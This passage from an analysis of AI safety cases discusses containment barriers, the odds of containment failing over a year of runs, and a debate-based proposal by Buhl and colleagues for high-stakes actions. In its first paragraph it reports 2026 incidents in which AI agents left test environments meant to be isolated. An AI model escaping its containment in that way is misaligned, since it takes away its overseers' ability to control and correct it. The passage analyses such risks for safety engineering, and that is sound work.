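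In 2026, AI companies reported that agents had left test environments that were supposed to be isolated. These incidents show that calling an environment isolated is not enough to establish low stakes. They do not show that a data center with no outside connection would leak, since a physical gap is a stronger barrier than software that filters a connection. A wrongly configured barrier is a human error, which the agent's error rate ε does not include. If containment fails in one run out of 1,000 and the agent does one run a day, the chance of at least one failure within a year is about 31%, and better debate training would not reduce it.

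Developers would therefore need separate evidence for the barrier, and would have to reconsider it whenever a similar barrier failed elsewhere. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of AI safety cases from the viewpoint of established safety engineering, supports this approach. It treats safety cases as dynamic documents and objects to a proposal to turn their arguments into fixed standards.

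For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail. They hope to have the system generate many candidate actions and debate them before it takes one. In the plant, the debaters would discuss opening the vent while it was still shut. This could reduce the number of bad actions, but Buhl and colleagues say it would not fully repair the fourth claim, because a single remaining error could still be catastrophic.
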